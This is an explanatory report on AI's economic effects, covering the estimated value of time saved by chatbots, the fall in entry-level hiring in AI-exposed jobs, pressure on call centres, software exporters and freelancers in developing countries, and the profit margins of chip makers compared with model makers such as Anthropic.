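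They illustrate this with one task, modifying existing software. It accounts for 4.3 percent of chats, or about 34 million of an estimated 800 million a week on all AI services. They estimate a person would need 3.54 hours without AI and 0.30 with it, a saving of 3.24 hours. At an American wage of $50.89 an hour, the time saved is worth $5.64 billion a week, or $293 billion a year.

All tasks in the 86 countries, valued at each country's own wages, add up to $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of those countries' combined GDP (the value of everything they produce). High-income countries account for 96 percent of the total. It has risen from $1.2 trillion in August 2025, mainly because the estimated number of chats nearly doubled. The average chat now concerns slightly lower-paid work than it did in early 2025, as AI has spread into education, sales and office jobs.

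The total depends heavily on how many chats there are, which Fan and Nguyen had to estimate. They start from 18.9 million monthly users of Claude's website and assume that half use it on any given day and have three chats each. That makes about 200 million chats a week. They then assume that Claude has a quarter of all professional AI use and multiply by four. Changing these two assumptions gives a range from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. (The table with this range puts the middle case at $2.9 trillion.)

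Even that range may be too narrow. They assume that 50 percent of Claude's monthly users are active each day, which is the top of their benchmark of 30 to 50 percent. At 30 percent, Claude would have about 120 million chats a week, fewer than the 150 million in their lowest scenario. Claude's market share is also hard to estimate, because it gets only 3 to 4 percent of visits to AI chatbots but a far larger share of the business market.

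Claude estimated how long each task takes with and without AI. Using the extremes of its stated uncertainty changes the total only slightly, to between $2.5 trillion and $2.9 trillion, but this check would not reveal a tendency to exaggerate across all tasks. The calculation also assumes that people would otherwise have done the work themselves. A shop owner who asks Claude for a program she would never have written gains the program but doesn't save the three hours it would have taken to write.

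Workers who save time by using AI do not necessarily earn more, and their employer may respond by employing fewer people. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) note in *AI Adoption and Inequality* that some people expect AI to reduce inequality because it will disrupt high-income jobs. Heavy use of AI in well-paid occupations could therefore be an early sign that workers in them will lose jobs or pay.

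### Are young workers finding it harder to get jobs?

The strongest evidence of losses comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month from ADP, a payroll company, and divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10 percent in the other three.

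For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there would have been 110 if those jobs had kept pace. There were 89, which is 19 percent below that level. This shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed jobs, though the data leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs. Wages also tend to adjust slowly, so hiring may change first.

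The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly ask Claude to do a task for them. Employment was steady or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is best at replacing knowledge that people can write down and teach, which makes up most of what recent graduates know. Experienced workers also know things they learned through practice, such as how to handle a difficult client.

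Two popular alternative explanations, higher interest rates and the end of the technology hiring boom, don't fit well. Higher interest rates should have hurt construction, which has little exposure to AI, more than office work. The gap also remains when the researchers exclude computer occupations or technology companies.

Education is a more serious problem. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced the difference to 9 points and made it less certain. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disruption to their studies during the pandemic. But AI itself may hurt graduates in particular, in which case accounting for education would hide part of its effect.

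Exposed occupations had also done unusually well early in the pandemic. About 13 points of their 30-point relative decline since mid-2020 only reversed those gains. The other 17 points came after late 2022 and left these occupations below where they had been before those gains.

### What explains the conflicting results

Studies in Scandinavia have found little or no effect of AI on young workers. The earlier version of Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study reported no effect on earnings or hours in early-career jobs. In Norway, 35 percent of workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe. According to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026), researchers there tried three methods and found a slight decline for people at the start of their careers, small enough to be due to chance. This result does not rule out a small effect.

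Timing may explain part of the disagreement. The Danish estimates stop after two years, while the American gap was still growing in mid-2026. The studies also make different comparisons. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not. If employers in both groups became more cautious about hiring beginners, that comparison could miss the change. The American study compares occupations, so it could pick up the change, but it could also pick up anything else that affected office jobs at the same time.

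The American firms are not typical either, because ADP's data include too many large firms and too many exposed jobs. In a national survey covering 2022 to 2024, young workers in the most exposed jobs fell behind those in the least exposed by only about 2 points, compared with 13 in the ADP data. The 2-point gap was small enough to be due to chance. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was more than 20 points in both sources. The results differ mainly in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights its survey. Some young people may also have found work at smaller firms outside ADP's sample.

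A 19 percent shortfall is therefore probably too high an estimate for the United States as a whole. It still seems likely that entry-level office hiring has declined, and AI is a plausible cause of some of the decline. Overall employment can hold steady despite this, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample.

Young people's employment can fall even in occupations where experiments find that novices gain from AI. It has fallen in customer support, for example. The experiment there measured agents who already had jobs, so its results don't include people whom a company no longer needed to hire.

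AI has so far given many of the lowest-paid workers little direct help and replaced few of them. Manual labour and cleaning, for example, are among the least exposed American occupations. These workers could still gain as customers, but they could also face more competition if young people who can't find office work apply for the same jobs.

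## What is AI doing to jobs in developing countries, including work for foreign clients?

Researchers have not found clear job losses from AI across developing countries as a whole. But they have found less demand for some office workers in South Asia and China, especially beginners, and for freelancers who do routine online tasks for foreign clients. Call centres now employ fewer people worldwide, though the Philippine industry was still growing in 2025. The affected jobs are a small part of total employment, but they include many of the better jobs open to young people.

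### How many jobs are exposed

The World Bank estimates in a press release (2026) that generative AI could automate 4.5 percent of existing jobs in developing countries and 14.2 percent in high-income countries. It could help workers in another 16.2 percent of jobs in developing countries and 18.7 percent in high-income ones. The share of jobs that AI could automate is therefore about three times as large in high-income countries, but the share where it could help workers is only slightly larger.

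In the foreword to the same report, the Bank's chief economist puts automation at less than a tenth of jobs in developing economies and more than a third in high-income ones. The first figure is consistent with the report's 4.5 percent, but the second is more than twice its 14.2 percent. The second is close to 32.9 percent, the sum of the report's high-income figures for automation (14.2) and augmentation (18.7). The foreword therefore probably compares automation alone in developing countries with automation and augmentation together in rich ones. It is fairer to compare automation alone in both, which is 4.5 percent against 14.2 percent.

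The 16.2 percent is an upper limit, since many of these workers can't use AI yet. In Latin America and the Caribbean, poor digital access limits the gains in up to half of the jobs that generative AI could make more productive, or about 17 million, according to the World Bank. A bookkeeper whose work AI could take over probably already has a computer, while a teacher whom it could help may not. The ILO, the UN labour agency, warns that developing countries may therefore see disruption before productivity gains.

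Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, provide separate estimates for 141 countries. They give each occupation the same exposure score everywhere, then average the scores according to how many people in a country do each job:

national exposure = the sum, over all occupations, of share of workers × exposure score

Luxembourg scores highest, at 0.37, and Burundi lowest, at 0.14. The share of workers in office and professional jobs explains most of the differences between countries. These jobs make up 61 percent of employment in the United States, 14 percent in India and 5 percent in Mozambique, where 73 percent of workers farm.

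Subsistence farmers, fishers and hunters account for 69 percent of Burundi's total score of 0.14. Their individual scores are low, but there are many of them, so the 0.14 does not mean that AI threatens 14 percent of the country's jobs. The World Bank's threshold excludes such low-scoring jobs.

Murugan and colleagues have no estimate for China, and they assume that a clerk in Delhi does the same tasks as a clerk in New York. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, judge tasks separately for each country and include all kinds of automation, not just AI. Their estimates range from 3.3 percent of tasks in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China. The gap between countries is much wider on this measure, so a manufacturing country with low exposure to chatbots may still be exposed to other kinds of automation.

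Women are more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries for which Murugan and colleagues could compare them, mainly because more women work in offices and sales. In the Philippines, the average exposure score is 0.30 for women and 0.22 for men. India and Pakistan are exceptions because women there are more likely to work on farms or in family businesses. Their lower exposure is hardly an advantage, since it partly reflects how few of them have office jobs. The gap can be larger for automation alone, as in Latin America and the Caribbean, where women are twice as likely as men to be at risk, according to the World Bank's *Quantifying the Jobs Potential of AI in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025).

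### Families that depend on wages from abroad

A family in a country with few office jobs can still lose income to AI if a relative working abroad supports them. Remittances, the money migrants send home, equaled 47.9 percent of Tajikistan's GDP in 2024. Most came from Russia, where jobs are more exposed to AI. Murugan and colleagues put Tajikistan's exposure at 0.22 when they count only jobs at home and 0.30 when they include remittances. Including remittances moves Tajikistan from the bottom quarter of countries to about the top quarter.

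Remittances equal about a quarter of GDP in Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, and more than 80 percent of the money comes from the United States. Counting remittances raised estimated exposure to AI in 18 of the 19 countries where remittances exceed a tenth of GDP.

The risk is real, but this method probably exaggerates it. It gives migrants the average exposure of all workers in the host country, although many migrants do building, cleaning or farm work that generative AI can't do. The score also depends on the weighting. Tajikistan's would be about 0.26 if it were a weighted average, with remittances counting for 48 percent and jobs at home for the rest. Migrants could still lose out if locals who can't find office work compete for their jobs.

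### What job advertisements show

Researchers have mostly used online job advertisements to study what has happened to jobs since ChatGPT's release, because official employment figures in many developing countries are late or incomplete.

The largest study, by Huang, Liu, Wang and Yu, covers 555 million job advertisements in 84 countries from early 2021 to mid-2025. It compares the half of occupations that AI could more easily replace with the other half, before and after ChatGPT's release. *Who Takes the Hit?* (2026), a seminar notice from the Asian economic research organization AMRO, reports that in high-income countries, advertisements for the more replaceable half fell by 5.8 percent relative to the rest, and that the effect grew over time. In middle- and low-income countries, the effect was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

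Losses may be larger than that average in some countries. The decline was greater where people used more AI, had more schooling and spoke better English, and in countries that specialized in trading digital services. India and the Philippines have several of these features. Low adoption seems to have protected other countries so far, but that protection would weaken as adoption rises.

The World Bank reports that generative AI reduced monthly job listings in South Asia by about 20 percent for the white-collar occupations that were most exposed and easiest to replace. Its much smaller figure for the region, a fall of 1.6 percent, covers all kinds of jobs and compares hiring at a fairly high level of exposure to AI with hiring at a fairly low one.

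The slowdown in South Asia was greater at firms with international connections than at purely local ones. A multinational can move a task to software or to another country more easily than a local firm can. Local firms have also been slower to adopt AI.

Generative AI also reduced job advertisements in China between 2018 and 2024, with the largest effects on entry-level jobs, well-paid positions and highly educated workers, particularly in bigger and richer cities. Beginners were hit hardest in India too. This resembles the decline in young people's employment in AI-exposed American jobs, although the American finding is based on payroll records of workers rather than job advertisements.

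Job advertisements are a sign that employers want to hire, and they can reveal a change before employment figures do. But one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none, and advertisements do not record dismissals. Many small employers in developing countries hire through relatives and friends and never post a job online, so a study of advertisements can describe large, formal employers fairly well but miss most of the labour market.

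Most of these results are also relative, so they don't show whether jobseekers have more or fewer exposed jobs to apply for. Suppose advertisements for exposed jobs rise from 100 to 113 while those for other jobs rise from 100 to 120. Advertisements for exposed jobs have fallen by 5.8 percent relative to the others, even though employers are advertising more of both. The result would be nearly the same if advertisements for exposed jobs fell from 100 to 94 while those for other jobs stayed at 100.

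AI has also created openings. The share of job advertisements that mention AI skills has risen sharply since 2023, but in early 2025 it was more than five times higher in high-income countries than in middle-income ones. In 2024, software developers, systems analysts and web developers accounted for 40 percent of these openings in developing countries. Part of the new demand is therefore in occupations that AI threatens, and beginners who would once have written simple code may not qualify for these jobs.

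### Call centres are shrinking worldwide but not everywhere

Business process outsourcing means call-centre, back-office and similar work for clients who are often abroad. It employs about 1.3 million people in the Philippines, and estimates of its share of the country's GDP range from 7 to 11 percent. India has about 36 percent of the world market for outsourced software and business services, and the industry there employs more than 4 million people.

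Global call-centre employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, so AI is a plausible but unproven cause.

Yet the Philippine industry association says its members' contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times article *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). That is nearly 5 percent of a workforce of 1.3 million. The association has reason to present its members as doing well, and its count includes back-office work as well as calls. Still, both reports could be right, because employment can fall worldwide while rising in the Philippines if companies automate some calls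 and send more of the rest abroad.

In an invented example, a client receives 1,000 support calls an hour. Before AI, each agent handles 10 calls an hour, and agents in the Philippines take 60 percent of the calls. An AI assistant then raises each agent's output by 15 percent, the average gain in the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. It also helps Filipino agents handle unfamiliar questions, so the client sends them 90 percent of the calls that still need a person.

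| | Before AI | AI answers 20% of calls | AI answers 50% of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls left for people | 1,000 | 800 | 500 |
| Calls per agent | 10 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Agents in the Philippines | 60 | 63 | 39 |
| Agents in the United States | 40 | 7 | 4 |
| All agents | 100 | 70 | 43 |

In the middle column, the Philippines gains jobs even though total jobs fall by 30 percent. But it gains them by taking over American work, and little of that work is left to take. Once AI answers half the calls, the Philippines loses a third of its jobs. Growth in 2025 is therefore poor evidence that the industry is safe, especially if AI can answer more calls each year.

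In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats. The world's largest call-centre company lost over a quarter of its market value in one morning, according to Under Development's *AI could keep poor countries poor*. That fall reflected investors' expectations about future profits, so it is weak evidence of how many agents lost their jobs. The chats an AI can complete are also probably the simpler ones.

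### Indian software services

Software exporters face a slightly different problem, because clients often pay for programmers' time. Suppose an Indian company charges $25 an hour for a project that takes 1,000 hours. If AI cuts the work to 600 hours and the hourly rate stays the same, the client pays $15,000 instead of $25,000. The company would then need two-thirds more projects like this one to keep its revenue and its programmers. It could instead charge a fixed price and keep some of the saving, but rivals with the same AI would probably undercut it.

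Cheaper software may well bring in those extra projects. Many businesses want software they can't afford, and companies need help connecting AI to their old systems. *How Generative AI Is Changing the Global South's IT Services Sector* (2024), from the American technology policy institute ITIF, predicts that AI will reduce demand for some digital services and increase it for others. It recommends retraining workers and spreading AI skills domestically.

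The fall in South Asian job listings suggests that the losses have started, but those listings cover many kinds of white-collar work, not just software exports. They also can't show whether exporters' sales are falling, because a company can sell as much as before and still hire fewer graduates if its programmers get more done.

### Freelancers who work for foreign clients

Online freelance platforms let a client in one country hire a worker in another for a single task, so changes in demand appear quickly. On Freelancer.com, clients in the United States, Australia, Britain and Canada posted half the jobs in 2019, and 28 percent of the freelancers were from India, according to *Making Talk Cheap* (2025).

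The World Bank writes that work outsourced to developing countries through one major platform fell by 39 percent in 2025, but the presentation it cites does not contain that figure or any data from 2025. *Automation without Borders* (Betai and Chen, 2026) covers January 2022 to December 2024 and estimates that contracts fell by 34 percent and their total value by 43 percent. In one place it gives 53 percent for the fall in value, apparently by reading a logarithmic change as an ordinary percentage. The correct conversion is about 41 percent.

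Betai and Chen estimated the 34 percent figure by comparing skills before and after ChatGPT's release. They measured exposure by asking an OpenAI model to score how well generative AI could perform each of more than 2,700 skills, repeating the question 100 times per skill. The figure is the estimated effect on a skill with average exposure, compared with a skill that AI could not perform at all, and is not a direct count of lost contracts. If some clients moved their spending from translation to video editing, for example, the platform's total loss would be smaller.

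Some of the model's scores look odd. It rated "ChatGPT Usage" among the easiest skills to automate and COBOL, an old programming language, among the hardest. Errors like these make the size of the effect less certain, but its direction is more believable because other researchers have found similar declines. Earlier research cited in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) found that posts for writing and coding on another leading platform fell by 21 percent relative to more manual work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Posts for image creation fell by 17 percent after AI image generators arrived.

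The losses were very uneven. Betai and Chen estimate that the number of active workers in developing countries fell by 35 percent. Those who stayed won 37 percent fewer contracts, but their average contract was worth 41 percent more. At those rates, a freelancer who once earned $1,000 from ten contracts would now earn roughly $890 from about six. The researchers could not distinguish the change in these workers' total earnings from zero, so the main losers were the people who stopped getting work. The share of jobs and earnings going to the top 1 percent of workers rose by 17 to 20 percentage points.

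Clients seem to be doing small, routine tasks themselves with AI and hiring people for larger ones. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares ChatGPT conversations with job posts on the freelance platform Upwork. Between early 2023 and early 2025, posts for content writing, a common use of ChatGPT, fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall. Posts for video and animation grew by about a third relative to Upwork posts overall.

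Of 63 kinds of work, 43 either had relatively little ChatGPT use and gained a larger share of job posts, or had heavy use and lost share. The other 20 showed the opposite pattern, so demand depends on more than whether a chatbot can help. Jobs that involved AI offered budgets about 52 percent higher than other jobs of the same kind in the same month, perhaps partly because they were larger projects.

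Chin and colleagues work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if people believe AI creates good freelance work. They also don't separate workers by country, and the better-paid projects may be going mainly to freelancers in rich countries. Betai and Chen found little evidence that workers were learning AI skills, although those who did learn them increased their earnings the most.

AI has helped some freelancers reach better clients. After ChatGPT's release, fluent but non-native English speakers on Upwork won significantly more clients in high-income countries, according to research by Cao and Li described in the National University of Singapore article *Levelling the playing field*. A designer in Dhaka whose proposals once sounded slightly foreign can now write as smoothly as one in Chicago, but so can her local competitors. Platforms already have far more workers than jobs, so much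 of the benefit may go to clients through lower prices.

### Does AI raise or lower demand for offshore workers?

The World Bank calls the evidence mixed. It cites one study that found AI increased the outsourcing of services to developing countries, one by Bastos and Nayyar that found no measurable effect, and one by Betai and Chen that found a large fall. The first study dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, so it doesn't cover the effects of software that can write emails itself. Bastos and Nayyar looked at American services trade, which includes far more than small online tasks.

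These results suggest that AI has quickly reduced demand for short, routine tasks that a client can give to a chatbot. It has had less visible effect on large contracts, where the client has trained the supplier's staff and connected its computer systems to the supplier's, and where a mistake could be expensive. These contracts also take years to expire, so some of the effect may not have appeared yet.

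The main reason to expect higher demand is that AI removes barriers of language and distance. Machine translation increased international trade on the shopping site eBay by 17.5 percent, according to research cited by the World Bank. But that trade was in goods, and the translation software did not replace the sellers. In services, the AI that helps a foreign worker write good English may also be able to do the rest of her job.

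### Does cheap labour lose its advantage?

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz raise a wider concern in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021). Many developing countries grew over the past half-century by joining the world economy and selling what they had in abundance, mostly cheap labour and natural resources. If AI lets the world produce the same goods and services with less of both, the prices of what these countries sell will fall.

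A country could then become poorer even as the world became richer. When a machine replaces workers in the same country as its owner, the government can tax the owner to help the workers. If the workers are in Manila and the owner is in California, the Philippine government may have no way to tax the owner. Korinek and Stiglitz add that AI favours a few dominant companies, most of them in rich countries.

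Low wages don't protect exporters from losing work to AI. Suppose a human agent costs $20 an hour in the United States and $5 in the Philippines, and an AI can do the same work for $2. A Philippine shop may have no reason to automate, but the American client does, and a Filipino agent would have to cost less than $2 to keep the contract. Employers in poor countries may therefore be slow to adopt AI while their exporters lose business to it.

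AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* argues that AI is now automating digital services faster than manual work, at an especially bad time for developing countries. Many are running out of opportunities to industrialize while still poorer than earlier developers were at that stage, and some have turned to digital services instead. Kenya, for example, is launching a policy meant to bring in a million outsourcing jobs over five years.

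Others expect AI to help workers in poorer countries. Frey (2025) argues that generative AI and remote-work platforms could let "virtual migrants" serve customers in rich countries without leaving home. *The Unexpected Consequences of GenAI for Globalization*, from the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, makes a similar case. It treats generative AI as an assistant that improves people's work, especially that of the less skilled, and helps them overcome language barriers.

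The dispute is largely about how much of a job AI can finish without a person. The Spanish business school IESE's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* also concludes that the result depends on how the technology develops. RIETI's description fits a worker who checks and corrects a chatbot's draft, but it fits less well when an AI completes a customer's request alone, as Klarna's assistant was already doing in 2024.

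Korinek and Stiglitz's argument is weaker for factories and farms, at least for now. Ethiopia and Viet Nam, for instance, export mainly the products of manual work, which generative AI barely affects. That could change if AI learns to control machines well enough to do routine manual tasks. In the World Bank's scenario for such a breakthrough, more than half of all jobs in developing countries would be exposed by 2035. Low wages would still discourage local automation, but a rich country with cheap, capable robots would have less reason to import clothes or electronics.

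Cheap labour has already lost some of its advantage in routine digital work, but the claim that it will lose that advantage everywhere is still a forecast. A country that hopes to grow through basic call-centre or data-entry work is taking a larger risk than one that already sells more complex services.

### Why small losses matter

If AI eliminated every job that the World Bank considers open to automation, more than 95 percent of jobs in developing countries would remain. But most of those are on farms, in shops or other small businesses, and many pay badly. The jobs open to automation are much more likely to offer a regular salary, a formal contract and a chance of promotion.

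Between 2006 and 2019, finance, professional services, and information and communication technology provided only 2 percent of Kenya's jobs but 19 percent of its economic growth. Workers in these industries spend their wages on rent, food and transport, which supports people who have never used AI. Their work for foreign clients also brings in foreign currency that the country needs to pay for imports.

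Young graduates have the most to lose, because they often start in routine office work. In parts of the Middle East and North Africa, youth unemployment already exceeds 25 to 30 percent, and educated young people are among the worst affected. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have tried to create jobs for them by becoming regional centres for exported services. Across the developing world, about 1.2 billion young people will reach working age over the next decade, according to World Bank economist Liu. A hiring freeze would leave many young people without the jobs they studied for, even if nobody is dismissed.

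In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the people who left call centres found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. People who leave call centres don't usually go back to farming.

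## Who is paid for building AI?

Companies that design and make AI chips currently earn far larger profits than companies that build AI models. Competition among model makers has passed part of the gain to their customers. Developing countries supply about a third of the world's AI hardware exports, but most of these come from a few middle-income countries, and low-income countries earn very little from them.

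### Who does what

Building an AI tool takes minerals, chips, data centres, training data, a model and finally an application. Economists call these stages the AI value chain.

| Stage | Main countries | Who earns wages | Who earns the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals | DR Congo, Rwanda and Nigeria (tantalum); China (gallium, rare earths) | Miners and refinery workers | Mine owners, traders and refiners |
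| Chips and servers | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Netherlands; also China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand | Engineers and factory workers | Mostly the leading chip companies |
| Data centres | Mostly high-income countries; also Brazil, Thailand, India and Malaysia | Builders, then a small technical staff | Cloud companies |
| Training data | Kenya, the Philippines and many others | People who label data | Labelling companies and their clients |
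| Models | United States and China | Researchers and engineers | Little profit yet at some companies, but large gains for early investors |
| Applications | Nearly everywhere | Software developers | Owners of successful start-ups, after paying for models and computing |

### Chip makers earn the most

Three chip companies reported record results in late 2026. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October, 93 percent of it from data centres. SK hynix of South Korea, which makes the memory chips that AI processors need, kept 80 percent of its revenue as operating profit (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). TSMC of Taiwan, which manufactures chips for Nvidia and others, kept 58.7 percent (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*).

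The table compares them with Anthropic, whose accounts became public when it prepared to sell shares. Operating profit is revenue minus running costs, before interest and tax.

| Company | Quarterly revenue, $ billion | Operating profit, $ billion | Profit per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 115.8 | 77.5 | $67 |
| SK hynix | About 79 | 62.8 | $80 |
| TSMC | 46.7 | 27.4 | $59 |
| Anthropic | 17.0 | −0.6 | −$3 |

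The three chip companies together made about $168 billion in three months. SK hynix and TSMC also make chips for phones and other products, so not all of that money came from AI.

Part of this profit is economic rent, meaning income above what was needed to bring the chips to market. Rent usually comes from market power or scarcity, and memory chips are scarce. SK hynix told investors that customers want more than twice as much as it can supply, according to the Chinese financial news story *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026). Its capacity is effectively sold out until 2029.

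SK hynix's rent for the quarter could have been roughly $59 billion. Its costs were about $16 billion, and customers paid $79 billion for its chips. If a 20 percent profit margin had been enough to keep it in business, it could have sold the same chips for $20 billion.

The true rent is probably smaller than that. Memory makers have gone through repeated slumps, and investors put up with the bad years because they expect good ones. Part of the profit will pay for new factories. The rent also may not last, since Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba are designing their own AI chips. But SK hynix expects the memory shortage to continue until 2030, partly because new factories take years to build.

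### Model makers pass much of their revenue on

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times that of a year earlier, but it made an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company mainly blamed computing bought on short-term contracts, which costs much more than computing under its multi-year deals. The loss also included a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity, which required no cash during the quarter. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8 percent of revenue, which is far below the chip makers' margins.

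Computing and infrastructure made up more than half of Anthropic's $34.5 billion of expenses in the first nine months of the year, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). For every $100 that customers paid, Anthropic therefore spent more than $50 on computing. If $30 of that was spent on Nvidia's products, Nvidia would keep about $20 as operating profit. Anthropic has also committed to spending $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with half due by the end of 2030. Much of its future revenue is therefore already promised to its suppliers.

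AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss over the nine months to an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had borrowed money from investors who could take shares instead of repayment. As the company became more valuable, so did those shares, and Anthropic recorded the increase as a loss, although the investors gained. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the company profitable and points out that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

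Anthropic's valuation depends on large profits later. Before its share offering, MarketWatch reported that the company was seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, and an analyst at the research firm PitchBook estimated its value at $1.42 trillion. The increase in value before the offering belongs to the founders, employees and investors who already held shares. New shareholders have little control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organized by its co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters.

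Alphabet designs chips and runs data centres as well as building models, so it can keep money that Anthropic, another model maker, has to pay to others.

### Do the gains go to a few firms or to their customers?

The World Bank argues in one chapter of its report that AI markets tend to become concentrated, which benefits owners more than users and workers. But in another chapter, it argues that competition and open-weight models are making AI cheap for everyone.

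Several features of the AI industry could concentrate it in a few companies. The cost of training keeps most new companies out. A company with many users collects more data, which it can use to improve its model and attract more users. Customers find it hard to leave once they have built their work around one supplier. A company that owns several stages of the supply chain can refuse to supply its rivals or charge them more.

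Giving people legal control over their data would do little to change this. A company can predict what one Nairobi trader will do from the records of thousands of similar traders, so it loses almost nothing if she withholds hers. The Bank therefore favours collective arrangements, such as cooperatives in which people pool their data and bargain together. Pilots in India and Kenya are still small.

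The case that AI developers face competition rests on the number of rivals and on falling prices. At least 94 companies developed more than 250 general-purpose models between 2018 and 2024, more than half of them with some form of open licence. Several models have led performance rankings at different times since early 2025. The price of ChatGPT-level ability fell by more than 99 percent in two years. Open-weight models also hold prices down, because the owner of a similar closed model can't charge much more without losing customers.

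The price of a given level of AI ability falls much faster than customers' bills. If a task that cost $1 last year now costs 10 cents, a firm can save 90 cents or pay $1 for a newer model that does the task better. Many choose the newer model. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million, or about 3.5 percent, between the second and third quarters. Its revenue still grew by 47 percent because customers used so much more.

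Profit margins are a better guide to who has power over prices than market shares, which depend on how one defines the market. Claude's share, for example, is far larger among businesses than among chatbot users in general. Anthropic's thin margin suggests that model makers can't yet charge much above their costs, while chip companies' margins of 59 to 80 percent suggest that chip companies can. Competition is therefore working fairly well for models and poorly for chips, and customers would pay less for AI if chips were cheaper.

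The accounts also slightly ease the World Bank's worry that prices are now below cost and may rise later. Anthropic's prices roughly cover its costs, although other companies may be selling below cost.

Competition among model makers could still weaken. Meta released several strong open models but made its newer Muse Spark closed. American technology companies also took part in about 70 percent of the deals involving AI models between 2020 and 2024, and a large company has less reason to undercut a rival it has invested in or bought.

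### What developing countries earn from hardware

Low-income countries take part in building AI mainly through mining. In 2025 the Democratic Republic of Congo produced 52 percent of the world's tantalum, a metal used in parts of advanced chips, and Rwanda produced another 16 percent. But raw minerals make up a tiny part of the price of a finished AI chip, so these countries earn little from each one.

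Processing usually pays better than mining. Guinea has the world's largest reserves of bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and sent 81.5 percent of its bauxite exports to China in 2022. Refining bauxite can also yield gallium, which makes chips faster and more efficient. China produces 99 percent of the world's gallium, partly because countries such as Guinea lack the means to process their own ore. Indonesia banned bauxite exports in 2023 to encourage companies to process it there.

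Manufacturing brings in far more. AI-enabling goods, such as chips, electronics and equipment for data centres, grew from about 13 percent of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17 percent by the end of 2025. Low- and middle-income countries supplied about a third of these exports by value, or 39 percent under a narrower definition. China supplied the most, followed by Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand.

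The Bank says lower-middle- and upper-middle-income countries split this third almost equally. That is hard to reconcile with its own ranking, since China, Mexico, Malaysia and Thailand are all upper-middle-income. Either way, low-income countries have almost none of it.

Export figures also overstate what a country earns. Suppose a factory in Mexico imports $90 of parts, including an American company's chips, and exports the finished server for $100. Trade figures record $100 of exports, but only $10 is left for Mexican wages, taxes and profit. If the factory has a foreign owner, part of that profit also leaves the country.

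Even so, assembly can lead to better-paid work. Malaysia spent decades assembling, testing and packaging chips and making simpler ones before a local company, SkyeChip, launched the country's first home-grown advanced AI chip in August 2025. Simpler chips, which go into cars and appliances, are a more realistic goal for a new producer. The machines that print them cost $5 million to $90 million each, compared with at least $220 million for those that print the most advanced chips, though most low-income countries could not afford either type.

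### Data centres and start-ups

In 2025, data centres received more than a fifth of the world's greenfield investment, which is foreign investment in new facilities. Brazil, Thailand, India and Malaysia were among the top ten recipients. The projects bring in foreign currency, but much of it goes straight back out to pay for imported chips and servers.

Data centres create few permanent jobs for their cost. Construction employs many people for a year or two, but most of the investment goes into machines that a small staff can keep running. The World Bank says only that the effect on jobs is still debated. Governments often offer tax breaks to attract data centres, which also need a lot of water and electricity. A country gains more if the owner pays ordinary taxes and the full price of power, and if local firms can use the computers.

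Start-ups can enter the market for AI applications more easily, since they can rent both the model and the computing power. The World Bank classified about 3,600 AI start-ups in developing countries and found that 72 percent adapt existing technology for other businesses, while fewer than 1 percent try to advance the technology itself. In 2025, India had more AI activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, than any high-income country in the Bank's sample except the United States.

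These figures show that many people are building applications, but not that they are making money. A start-up in São Paulo that charges a farm $10 a month might pay $3 of that to foreign suppliers of models and computing. It keeps more as those suppliers' prices fall, unless local rivals force it to charge less. Its advantage has to come from something the rivals lack, such as good data on Brazilian crop diseases.

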